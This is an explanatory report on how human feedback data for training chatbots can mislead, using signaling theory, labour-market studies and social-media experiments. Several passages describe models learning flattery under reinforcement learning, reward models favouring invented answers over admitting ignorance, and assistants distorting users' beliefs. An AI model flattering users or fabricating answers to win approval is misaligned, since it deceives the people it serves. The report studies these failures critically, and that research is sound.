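# Separating Genuine from Performative Endorsement in Human Feedback Data

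## What human feedback records, and how approval can mislead

Human feedback data records how people respond to an AI system's output, including the ratings they give, the answers they choose over others, the messages they send next, and the code they keep. Developers use it to train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to decide which version of a model to release. Both uses treat a person's approval as evidence that the output was good. But people approve of things for many reasons, and the data usually doesn't record which reason applied.

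Suppose a student asks a chatbot to check her solution to a physics problem. The chatbot's correction contains a mistake, but she doesn't notice it, types "thanks, that helps" and clicks the thumbs-up button. A developer can probably infer from the click that nothing in the answer struck her as wrong. The developer can't infer that the answer was right, because she wasn't able to judge that, and may not even be able to infer that she liked it, since some people thank a chatbot out of habit.

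In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students rated AI feedback on their physics solutions. Those who received correct feedback rated its correctness at 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 among those who received incorrect feedback. The difference was not statistically significant, but only nine students received incorrect feedback, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a stronger result. Participants answered questions with help from a chatbot called Theta, and when Theta was wrong, their accuracy fell from 67% to 25%. Yet they were slightly more confident in their answers, asked fewer follow-up questions and spent about eight seconds less on each question. Their ratings of Theta's justifications did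 not reliably change. A developer who saw only their behavior could have concluded that Theta had served them well.

### From a click to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on such reactions. Nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from a chatbot, so developers use preference data as a proxy, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two steps. Developers first collect comparisons from many crowdworkers and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that outputs a number predicting how much people would approve of a given piece of text. The language model then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring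 responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The usual link between comparisons and scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, describes it as the backbone of reward modeling. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it reads:

$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

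Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the reward scores of the two responses. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. To fit a reward model, the developer starts with the raters' choices and looks for the scores that best predict them.

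Suppose 100 raters compare a correct answer with a fluent wrong one. Thirty of them check the facts, and all thirty choose the correct answer. The other seventy judge by tone, and sixty of those prefer the wrong answer, so it wins 60 to 40. The formula doesn't account for which raters checked the facts, so the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning will then push the language model toward answers like it.

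Plain carelessness does less harm. Suppose 90% of attentive raters would choose the correct answer, but a fifth of all raters click at random. The correct answer still leads, though its share drops to 82% and its log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.5. A user who gives everything a thumbs-up is also fairly harmless, since her clicks carry no information about which answer to prefer. Approval is damaging when it depends on some feature of the response other than its quality, such as a confident tone or a compliment.

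Thumbs data is slightly different, because the person judges one response without comparing it with another. Developers can still train on these single-bit labels directly, using methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or use them to build an extra reward signal. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and academic collaborators, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) still describe human feedback as central, though they note that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave.

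The same reactions help decide which models get released. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's checks before a launch: benchmark tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and finally an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with everyone else's. The same kind of evidence can therefore be used both to train a model and to evaluate it. If raters preferred the fluent wrong answer during training, test users will probably prefer it too, and the A/B test will count the error in the model's favor.

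### The kinds of signal and what each costs

| Signal | What the person does | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and emoji reactions | Clicks a button under a response | About a second, and sometimes the privacy of the conversation |
| Pairwise comparison | Reads two responses and picks one | Minutes of reading if they are careful, almost nothing if they are not |
| Survey | Answers questions about satisfaction or accuracy | Some minutes, often in return for pay |
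| Engagement | Keeps chatting, follows links, comes back | Time, which people can spend without deciding to |
| Follow-up message | Thanks, corrects, complains or asks again | A sentence they may have needed to write anyway |
| Kept or purchased work | Leaves the code in place, or pays for the result | Money, or responsibility for faults that appear later |

People give up some privacy when they click a thumbs rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even when the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its commercial products, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years when a user clicks, and may train on it after removing the link to the user's identity. Presumably few people have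 this in mind when they click. The loss of privacy can't deter careless clicks from people who don't know about it, so it doesn't make their clicks more informative.

Low effort has not made thumbs common, either. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant at Google, 372 users took about 36,000 conversational turns over nine weeks and rated roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. The developers of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, found ratings on fewer than 2% of its reports. They explain in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) that they chose link clicks as their measure of success instead, partly because people who clicked links were likelier to return than people who gave a thumbs-up. (A return visit is itself only a behavior, of course, so this validates one proxy against another.)

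Written approval is also rare. Positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), because satisfied users often leave without comment. Users who have given up also leave, and the log looks the same for both.

Feedback that takes more effort to give does not always carry much more information. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) includes a test of this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators gave choices, scores and written comments. The choices alone captured most of what was needed to recover the annotators' aggregate preference, and the scores and comments added only a little. The test did not measure whether the annotators were right to prefer what they did. Extra effort also may not separate sincere feedback from faked feedback. In signaling models from economics and biology, that depends on whether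 sending the signal puts a heavier burden on someone who is faking.

### Three tests: sincere, informed, reflective

Approval can mislead because the person doesn't mean it, because they mean it but don't know whether the output is any good, or because they would later take it back. Each of these failures needs its own check. In this report, *genuine endorsement* is approval that is sincere, informed about the outcome and still held on reflection. *Performative endorsement* is approval expressed for its effect, for reasons such as politeness, reputation, payment or influence, whatever the person thinks of the output. Some approval is neither. If the physics student meant her thanks, for example, her click was sincere but uninformed. A performative thank-you can also follow a good answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer was good.

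To check sincerity, a researcher needs some access to what the person privately thought. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 paid participants to chat with an AI system about tasks of their own choosing and to note their reactions where the system could not see them. The private notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations, so anyone reading only the messages would have missed more than half of the recorded dissatisfaction. Politeness is one explanation for the gap, but perhaps not the main one, because people often skip the complaint and ask for what they want next. For example, one participant who found a travel checklist too generic requested a more structured one. Writing down reactions may also have sharpened them, as the researchers acknowledge.

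Some developers already discount courtesy when scoring user reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs the language model doing the scoring not to count a user's thanks as a clear verdict if they are for the effort rather than the result.

When the correct answers are known, researchers can check whether approval is informed. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people correct answers, fabricated answers and, in most conditions, refusals to answer. Participants could partly tell correct answers from fabricated ones, rating the fabrications about 0.8 points less accurate on a five-point scale and about 0.75 points less satisfying. Refusals were far less satisfying still, scoring 1.2 when no explanation was given, close to the bottom of the scale, and only 1.9 even when they were rare and came with a reason. A reward model fitted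 to these satisfaction ratings would therefore favor inventing an answer over admitting ignorance, although the raters had some idea that the inventions were less accurate. The participants had no stake in the answers, and someone about to act on medical or legal advice might well feel differently about a refusal, but most people rating a chatbot's answer have not yet acted on it either.

The reflective test is the hardest to run because it needs the same person to give a second judgment later. Sharma and colleagues come closest to running it. They drew more than 500,000 rated conversations from Claude's user feedback and used a language model to flag those in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments on the user's behalf or take over a personal decision. Flagged conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up than the overall baseline, as did conversations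 in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. The share fell well below baseline when users had already acted on the assistant's help against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me".

A rating probably captures regret only if the user feels it before submitting the rating. The users who regretted sending a drafted message knew exactly what it said when they sent it, so better information about the text would not have helped. The evidence is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response.

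The reflective test should not treat second thoughts as the truth, because a later self may be no wiser. Lambert points out that preferences drift, even during labeling, and depend on how the question is framed, which undermines the utility theory that developers use to justify a single reward score. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people also have preferences about their own preferences. Sharma and colleagues allow that high ratings for deferential conversations might reflect a lasting wish to defer. The test can use a weaker requirement, that approval survive ordinary events such as finding out how the advice worked. If a developer trains a model on approval that would not survive such events, that approval will have changed by the time the model is in use.

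### Rater, outsider, model

Three sources can distort the feedback record. The most familiar is the rater, who may be polite, hurried or flattered, or may not know enough to judge the response. Better instructions and spot checks can reduce some of these distortions.

Outsiders pose a different problem. Public leaderboards rank models by visitors' votes, so anyone who wants a particular model to look good can try to vote for it. Collecting more votes doesn't prevent this if the manipulator supplies them. There is also a financial motive. According to Lambert, Arena, the best-known of these sites, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell model testing to companies.

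The last source is the model, which can make approval misleading even when every rater is sincere. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever tended to come before approval. If compliments raise the score of a mediocre answer, training produces more compliments, even though no one intends it and the model has no plan to flatter. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days after a shift of this kind. Reward models with broader aims do not fully prevent it. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, and found that it sometimes scored the response more likely to distort a user's beliefs or decisions higher than the alternative. They had chosen their 360 test prompts to provoke such responses, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

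This also limits how far a developer can rely on past checks. A study might find that thumbs-up ratings tracked accuracy quite well for last year's model. But a new model trained on those ratings gives answers that differ in precisely the features that drew thumbs-up, so the developer has to measure the relationship again.

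## When a signal can be trusted: cost, trade-offs and cheap talk

Economists and biologists have long studied what one party can learn from another who knows more and may want to mislead. An employer has to judge applicants who all want the job, and a female bird has to choose among males that would all benefit from mating with her. People who rate a chatbot's answers are in the applicants' position, and the developer who trains on their ratings is in the employer's. Since the 1990s, theorists have shown that the obvious safeguard, making messages costly to send, is not quite the right condition for trust, because free messages can be honest and costly ones can be worthless.

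### What free messages can convey

A thumbs-up is close to what economists call *cheap talk*, a message that is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Cheap talk fails when every sender wants the receiver to believe the same thing. In an example from a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good. Cheap talk works when both sides want the same outcome, because the sender would only hurt herself by lying. A user who wants an accurate assistant, and expects the developer to use her click to build one, has no reason to click dishonestly.

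*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when the two sides' interests are close but not identical. In its model, a sender privately observes some quantity and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. To apply the textbook version to ratings, let the quality of an answer, $t$, be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer (the receiver) wants to give the answer a score equal to $t$. The rater (the sender) wants it to get $t + b$, where $b$ measures her bias, which might come from warmth toward the model or a hope of seeing more answers of that type. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual score and the score they wanted.

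Exact reports can't last under these conditions. If the developer took the reports at face value, the rater would add $b$ to each one. The developer would learn to subtract $b$, and the rater would then exaggerate further. Vaguer reports can last, in which the rater names only the interval that $t$ falls in, such as "poor" or "good". The developer's best response is to score the answer at the midpoint of that interval.

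Now take an answer whose quality lies exactly on the border between two intervals. The rater must be indifferent between the two labels there, or she would shift the border. So the score she wants, $t + b$, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. A little algebra then shows that each interval must be longer than the one below it by $4b$. If the shortest has length $L$, then $N$ intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when

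$$N L + 2N(N-1)b = 1$$

Since $L$ must be positive, $N$ different messages are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the rater can convey at most three grades. The borders between them fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two messages are impossible, and the developer learns nothing.

A rater with a bias of 0.05 can convey only three distinct grades on a five-star scale; conveying all five would require a bias below 0.025. Her top grade is the vaguest, covering every answer above 0.47, while her bottom grade covers only the worst 13%. With a bias of 0.2 and a thumbs button, she would give a thumbs-down to the worst tenth of answers and a thumbs-up to the rest, so her complaints would be far more informative than her praise. Even so, a modest bias leaves a lot of information in free ratings.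 At a bias of 0.05, three grades remove 81% of the squared error that the developer would make by scoring every answer 0.5, and an up-or-down vote removes 72%.

These figures describe an equilibrium, so they hold only if the rater and the developer both follow it. There is always another equilibrium in which the rater clicks at random and the developer ignores the clicks, and neither can do better by changing alone. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before seeing the answer, both would prefer the equilibrium with the most grades, but that doesn't guarantee they will reach it. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof that graded equilibria exist, and the theorem still stands.) Laboratory tests are fairly encouraging. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders conveyed less as their interests moved away from the receiver's, as the theory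 predicts, but their messages were consistently more informative than predicted. Perhaps some people dislike lying, which would make ratings more informative too.

The equilibrium also requires the developer to know the bias and correct for it. A reward model fitted to raw ratings does not include this correction, which matters whenever the bias varies between responses, for example when flattery makes raters more generous.

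### Spence's job market

When a sender would always gain by exaggerating, talk is not enough, and a good candidate has to do something that a worse one would not. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how education could serve this purpose even if it taught people nothing useful. In Spence's model, an employer can't observe applicants' productivity before hiring them. Group I members will produce 1 unit of value and Group II members will produce 2. Anyone can acquire a level of education $y$, which costs a Group I member $y$ and a Group II member $y/2$. These costs include time and mental strain as well as money.

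Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least $y^*$ of education is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and sets wages to match. Nobody gains by going past $y^*$ or by stopping partway, so everyone chooses either 0 or $y^*$. A Group I worker gets 1 without education and $2 - y^*$ with it, so she chooses none if $y^*$ is above 1. A Group II worker gets $2 - y^*/2$ with education, which is more than 1 if $y^*$ is below 2. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, education would leave a Group I worker with 0.5 and a Group II worker with 1.25, compared with 1 for either without it. The employer's belief is then correct, so the employer has no reason to change it. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*.

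Separation can be wasteful. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves the productive workers with less and doesn't improve the sorting. Everyone may even be worse off than without separation. If the two groups are equally large, an employer who couldn't tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than even Group II workers get, after costs, in any separating equilibrium.

There are also *pooling equilibria*, in which both groups choose the same level of education and the employer learns nothing from it. Everyone may skip education, or everyone may acquire it because the employer takes its absence as a sign of low productivity. If the groups are equal in size, such a requirement can persist as long as the required level is below 0.5. Spence points out that a job could therefore have a stable prerequisite that serves no function.

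If education costs both groups the same, it can't separate them, however high that cost is. Unequal costs are necessary, though not always sufficient. If education is available only in amounts of 1 or 3 units, for example, 1 unit doesn't deter Group I, and 3 units cost Group II more than it gains from the higher wage.

The employer in Spence's model finds out how productive people are after hiring them, and can drop a belief that proves wrong. A developer usually lacks this check, and one who assumes that long, detailed reviews come from sincere users may never collect evidence against the assumption.

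### The same arithmetic for a rater

To apply this to feedback, suppose that a rater gains $B$ when others count her as someone who endorses an answer. The gain could be a payment, a better reputation, or influence over which model wins, and she gets it whether or not she means what she says. Endorsing costs $c_s$ to a sincere person and $c_p$ to a pretender. Each of them endorses if the gain exceeds the cost, so the signal separates them when

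$$c_s < B < c_p$$

With $B = 5$, three possible sets of costs work out as follows.

| Cost if sincere | Cost if pretending | Who endorses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Everyone |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |
| 2 | 8 | Only the sincere |

If an endorsement brings a benefit of 5 and costs everyone 2, pretenders still gain 3 by giving it. A cost of 10 for everyone deters pretenders and sincere people alike. If the cost is 2 for sincere people and 8 for pretenders, sincere people gain 3 and pretenders would lose 3, so the endorsement is good evidence of sincerity even though it costs sincere people little.

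A signal can also be trusted when its benefits, rather than its costs, differ between sincere people and pretenders. If endorsing costs everyone 4, but a sincere person gains 6 and a pretender only 3, only the sincere will endorse. Buying software may work this way, since everyone pays the same price but people who don't expect to use the product get nothing for their money.

Signaling costs separate sincere from performative endorsement only if they differ between sincere and insincere raters. Spence notes that these costs can be related to one kind of ability and not to another. A 20-minute questionnaire is a greater burden on a busy person than on an idle one, so completed questionnaires may identify people with free time rather than people who liked the product. A difference in costs also can't reveal something the rater doesn't know. Someone who sincerely admires a wrong answer faces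 the same costs as any other sincere rater and will endorse it, so the cost difference tests only sincerity.

### Handicaps and their critics

Biologists met the same problem in animal displays. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that females can rely on a peacock's train as a sign of fitness because it is a handicap that only a fit male can survive. He later generalized this into the *handicap principle*, which holds that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". He also held that the waste itself makes the display convincing, much as burning money might prove that someone is rich. Many biologists found this odd, since natural selection normally favors efficiency. Then in 1990 Alan Grafen presented a mathematical model as a vindication of Zahavi, and the handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

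Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, retell this history and argue that Grafen misread his own model. The example that Grafen used, which Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) work through in *A general signalling theory*, gives a male's fitness as

$$w = p^r q^a$$

Here $a$ is the size of his display and $q$, a number between 0 and 1, is his quality. His chance of survival is $q^a$, and $p^r$ is his reproductive success, which depends on how females respond. If a strong male ($q = 0.7$) and a weak male ($q = 0.5$) each increase their display from 1 to 2, the strong male's chance of survival falls by 30%, from 0.70 to 0.49, and the weak male's falls by 50%, from 0.50 to 0.25. If the larger display also raises reproductive success by 60%, the strong male's fitness rises by 12% ($1.6 \times 0.7 = 1.12$), while the weak male's falls by 20% ($1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.80$). The weak male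 does better with the smaller display, so females can infer quality from display size.

This calculation does not require the signal to be wasteful. The strong male displays because he benefits from it, and he would benefit more if the display cost him less. The weak male does not copy him because he would lose by doing so. As Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom pointed out in 2001, along with several other theorists at around that time, a signal can be free for honest senders and still be reliable, provided that dishonest senders would lose by using it. The cost to a sincere rater could fall from 2 to 0, or even to −1 if she enjoys giving praise, and only sincere raters would endorse as long as pretending still cost 8.

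Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general proof. Suppose a young bird can beg for any amount $z$ of food and gets a benefit $B(z)$ from it. Begging also has other effects on its fitness, $T(z)$, so its total fitness is $w(z) = B(z) + T(z)$. A parent does best by giving a chick in this condition the amount $\hat{z}$. For begging to be honest, the chick must also do best by asking for exactly $\hat{z}$, so $w$ has to peak there. That requires

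$$T'(\hat{z}) = -B'(\hat{z})$$

together with a condition that $w$ curves downward at that point. Both conditions concern how $T$ changes as the chick asks for more or less. Neither of them restricts the value of $T$ at $\hat{z}$, which is what an honest chick actually pays. That value can be a cost, zero, or even a benefit.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the idea on 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly assigned each sender high or low quality, and the sender chose a strong or a weak signal. Every sender earned 1,200 forints if the receiver handed over a resource. The receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or withholding it from a low-quality one.

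The researchers tested nine versions of the game by varying two amounts. The first was the extra cost of choosing the strong signal over the weak one, which was zero, 1,500 forints for everybody, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. The second was the total amount high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, which was 100 forints, zero, or −100 (they received 100 forints).

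The extra cost affected reliability much more than the total price did, though the comparison is slightly uneven because the price varied by only 200 forints and the extra cost by as much as 1,500. When low-quality senders faced the higher extra cost, honesty was very high even in the version that paid high-quality senders to use the strong signal. On Zahavi's account, a signal that honest senders profit from sending shouldn't work at all.

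Evidence from animals also gives little support to Zahavi's principle. Számadó and colleagues list studies of peacocks' trains, deer antlers and bowerbirds' bowers that failed to find the costs the principle predicts. They add that many signals are both honest and costly, but that this doesn't show that the cost makes them honest.

Biernaskie and colleagues defend costly signaling theory in a 2014 passage quoted by Számadó and colleagues. They say the theory is fundamentally about the potential cost of faking, and they expressly include honest signals that cost their senders very little. On that reading, the theory's defenders and critics agree about the mechanism and disagree mainly about what to call it. Számadó and colleagues reply that the word "cost" has repeatedly led researchers to measure the wrong thing, such as how much energy a display uses.

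In many cases, deterring fakers has the side effect of imposing a cost on honest senders, because there is no way to burden only the fakers. In Spence's example, any given amount of education costs a productive worker half what it costs an unproductive one. The requirement has to be above 1 to deter unproductive workers, so productive workers bear a cost of more than 0.5. Similarly, suppose a review site can change only the length of its questionnaire, and each question is four times as burdensome for a pretender, who has to invent the details, as for a sincere reviewer. Deterring a pretender who stands to gain 5 then means imposing a cost of more than 1.25 on every sincere reviewer.

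Számadó wrote or co-wrote nearly all of these critiques, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. But the main point already follows from Spence's inequality, which compares the two groups' signalling costs and sets no minimum for the better group.

The trade-off account also predicts when signals will mislead: Számadó and colleagues expect dishonesty wherever honest and dishonest senders face the same trade-off. If an edible butterfly can grow warning colors as easily as a poisonous one, both will have them. They also discuss animals that put more effort into display when they are close to death, apparently because they have little future to lose. The human equivalent might be a rater who is about to leave a platform and no longer cares about her reputation there. Reputation and punishment can keep cheap talk honest only among people who expect to face the consequences.

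### Cues that are hard to fake

Some cues are reliable because the sender can hardly change them. Biologists call such a cue an *index*. The usual example is the roar of a red deer stag. The resonances in the roar depend on the length of the vocal tract, which in turn depends on body size, so a small stag supposedly can't sound like a large one. An index doesn't have to be expensive, since the link to the thing it indicates is physical. (Spence uses the same word differently. His indices are attributes that an applicant can't alter, such as age, whether or not they have anything to do with ability.)

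Számadó and colleagues doubt that indices are a separate explanation of honesty. They say that nobody has properly tested the supposed physical limits, and that it is very hard to tell whether an animal can't fake a signal or merely wouldn't gain by faking it. The philosophers Simon Huttegger, Justin Bruner and Kevin Zollman made a related objection in *The Handicap Principle Is an Artifact* (2015), arguing that the sharp line between indices and fakeable signals comes from the way theorists build their models, and that cost is just one of several things that can prevent deception. It seems sensible to treat fakeability as a matter of degree.

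In feedback data, the most likely indices are reactions that people don't deliberately control, such as where they look or how they move the mouse. But an index is evidence only of the thing it is tied to. An involuntary smile may show that a person was amused, but not whether the answer was correct. Training a model on smiles would also weaken them as evidence, as training on thumbs-up can, because the model could learn to add jokes to poor answers.

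### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Job applications provide some of the best evidence of what happens when a signal becomes much easier to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the platform added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

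Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18. Most of the score reflected how closely the proposal addressed the particular job, with less weight on things like clear English. A proposal that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no points for tailoring. They also used the platform's click records to roughly measure effort as the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged about a minute and a half.

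On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent, but they could use tailoring as a sign of it.

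By the spring and summer of 2024, the same relative advantage was worth only $14.85. Proposals from the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer tended to score lower. Tailoring no longer predicted five-star work, although effort still did. The later sample of hired workers is much smaller (1,659 against 8,185), but the estimate for tailoring is close to zero and precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. Proposal scores varied more than before, and employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could infer much less about the worker from the difference.

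This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed over the same period, including the number of applications per job, which more than doubled. Still, the timing points to AI. Before ChatGPT, three extra points on the scale went with a 30% to 40% better chance of getting the job. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool.

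Galdin and Silbert also estimate the effect of losing the signal completely, by simulating the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability win jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth win them 14% more often. Nobody has observed changes of that size, and employers in 2024 were still giving tailored proposals some weight.

In Galdin and Silbert's model, the proposals were informative because able workers found it easier to put in the effort. The amount of effort can't have been the reason, since a minute and a half was never much. The model assumes that able workers found it easier, and Galdin and Silbert didn't measure this directly. AI tools then made tailoring nearly effortless for everybody, which removed most of the difference between workers.

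Other studies suggest that AI improves weaker applicants' letters most. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the same platform and found that access to the AI tool led to more tailored letters and more callbacks. Letters improved most among people who had written poorly before. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that language models help weaker applicants' letters most, but these applicants don't get more interviews, because the improvements are in standardized passages, which recruiters give less weight. But in Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can either flatten the differences between applicants or make differences in skill clearer, depending on conditions. If skilled people get more out of the tools than unskilled people, an AI-assisted letter could be a better signal than an unassisted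 one.

Written feedback has the same weakness as cover letters. A developer might once have taken a detailed review as a sign that the reviewer had tried the product, but a language model can now write such a review in seconds for someone who hasn't.

### Does faking cost more than meaning it?

In this theory, the test for any feedback signal is whether sending it costs an insincere person more than a sincere one, given what each stands to gain. A high cost alone doesn't show that the signal is sincere.

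How far a signal can be trusted depends partly on what people gain by faking it. Someone alone with a chatbot usually gets nothing from an insincere thumbs-up except the feeling of having been polite, so a click can be sincere even though it takes almost no effort. On a public leaderboard, where votes can affect a company's sales, the gain from faking may be large, and an equally easy click is much weaker evidence. To assess a click, a developer therefore needs to know who is clicking and what they get for it.

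If there is something to gain, the developer has to compare how much effort careful and careless rating take. Paid comparison work favors careless raters, because they collect the same fee as careful ones for less effort. Suppose the fee is 5, and a rater would need at least 6 to read carefully but only 1 to click at random. Then only careless raters will take the job. Longer responses make the problem worse because they add to the work of careful reading but hardly affect random clicking.

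Raising the fee to 8 would bring the careful raters back, but it would also give the careless ones more reason to stay. The developer also has to make carelessness unprofitable, for example by hiding some comparisons with known answers in the task and paying only the raters who get all of them right. A random clicker has a one-in-sixteen chance of passing four such checks, which cuts her expected fee to 0.5, less than the cost of clicking. A careful rater who passes them all still earns 2 more than the work costs her.

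## Approval given for an audience: public likes and polite ratings

An audience changes what people gain or lose by expressing approval. An employee who praises her manager's speech in a meeting may get credit for it whether or not she liked the speech. Someone who admires an unpopular politician may keep quiet because of what the neighbors would say. An audience can therefore lead people to fake approval or hide it. The best measurements of both effects come from advertisements, social media posts and freelance work, and they apply only partly to someone rating a chatbot's answer in private.

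### Liking and clicking on WeChat

The Chinese messaging app WeChat places ads in a feed of friends' posts. A user's friends can see when she likes an ad, but not when she clicks on it to learn more. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks*, used this difference in a field experiment with 82 ads and more than 5.5 million impressions. They randomly assigned users to see an ad with no likes, one like, or all the likes it had actually collected. Randomization separated the effect of the likes from the quality of the ads, since a good ad attracts both likes and clicks.

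The first like raised the rates of both liking and clicking by nearly one percentage point, according to Lin's university, HKUST. That is a large effect for ads, which most people ignore. Further likes made users more likely to add their own, but on average no more likely to click.

If the additional likes had persuaded people that the ad was worth their attention, clicks should have risen too. Huang and Lin therefore attribute the extra liking mainly to conformity, which affects public responses more than private ones. On this reasoning, the gap between likes and clicks measures social pressure.

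Comparing likes with clicks is a rough measure because a like takes one tap and a click takes the user out of her feed, so the same information might affect them differently. One friend's like may also have been all the evidence people wanted before deciding whether to click. Three online lab studies make the social explanation more plausible. In these studies, making likes visible strengthened conformity, and suggesting to participants that likes reflected peer pressure made them less willing to click.

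The lab result about clicking also complicates the measure. *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Huang and Lin, 2026) attributes the flat click rate to users discounting the later likes because they suspect those likes are mere conformity. The later likes may then contain some real information whose effect on clicks is offset by this suspicion. Additional likes did increase clicks for lesser-known brands, about which users had little other information, so some of the extra liking for those brands may have come from a better opinion of the ad.

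Likes are hard to use as data because they are not independent votes. Some people may like an ad because others already have, so an ad with twenty likes has not necessarily impressed twice as many people as an ad with ten.

### When liking is embarrassing

Until June 2024, anyone on X (formerly Twitter) could see which posts another user had liked. X's director of engineering argued that this discouraged people from liking "edgy" posts because they feared trolls or wanted to protect their public image, according to Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024). On June 12, X hid each like from everyone except the person who gave it and the post's author.

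X's owner, Elon Musk, announced a "massive increase in likes" the same day. His chart showed as many as 22,000 likes a minute, up from about 18,000 a week earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *X moves to hide post likes to ‘protect your privacy’*. But a few hours of raw counts can't show why likes rose. Some users replied that the likes came from bots, or were for posts complaining about the change.

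Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, looked for an effect over a longer period with a comparison group. They collected 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, with 324 million likes in total, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. About three-quarters of the accounts belonged to people whose posts a user might hesitate to like in public, such as politicians, political influencers, OnlyFans creators, and people on the Southern Poverty Law Center's list of extremists. The rest belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

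The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose likes rose by 5% for the singers' group and by 15% for the politicians' group. The 5% presumably reflects something that affected the whole platform, so the researchers would attribute only the remainder, about 9.5% (1.15 / 1.05 ≈ 1.095), to the privacy change. This works only if likes for both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the privacy change.

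Likes for the risky accounts rose by 1% relative to the others (95% confidence interval −2.3% to 4.4%). The researchers also compared likes with reposts on the same risky posts, since reposts stayed public throughout. That comparison gave an estimate of −1% (interval −2.5% to 0.5%). The results were similar four months after the change.

The privacy change is an unlikely cause of the apparent rise in likes for a few groups. Likes rose by 6% for the listed extremists and by 13% for left-leaning influencers, but they also rose by 11% for actors, whom few people are embarrassed to like. Likes also didn't rise relative to reposts for any risky group.

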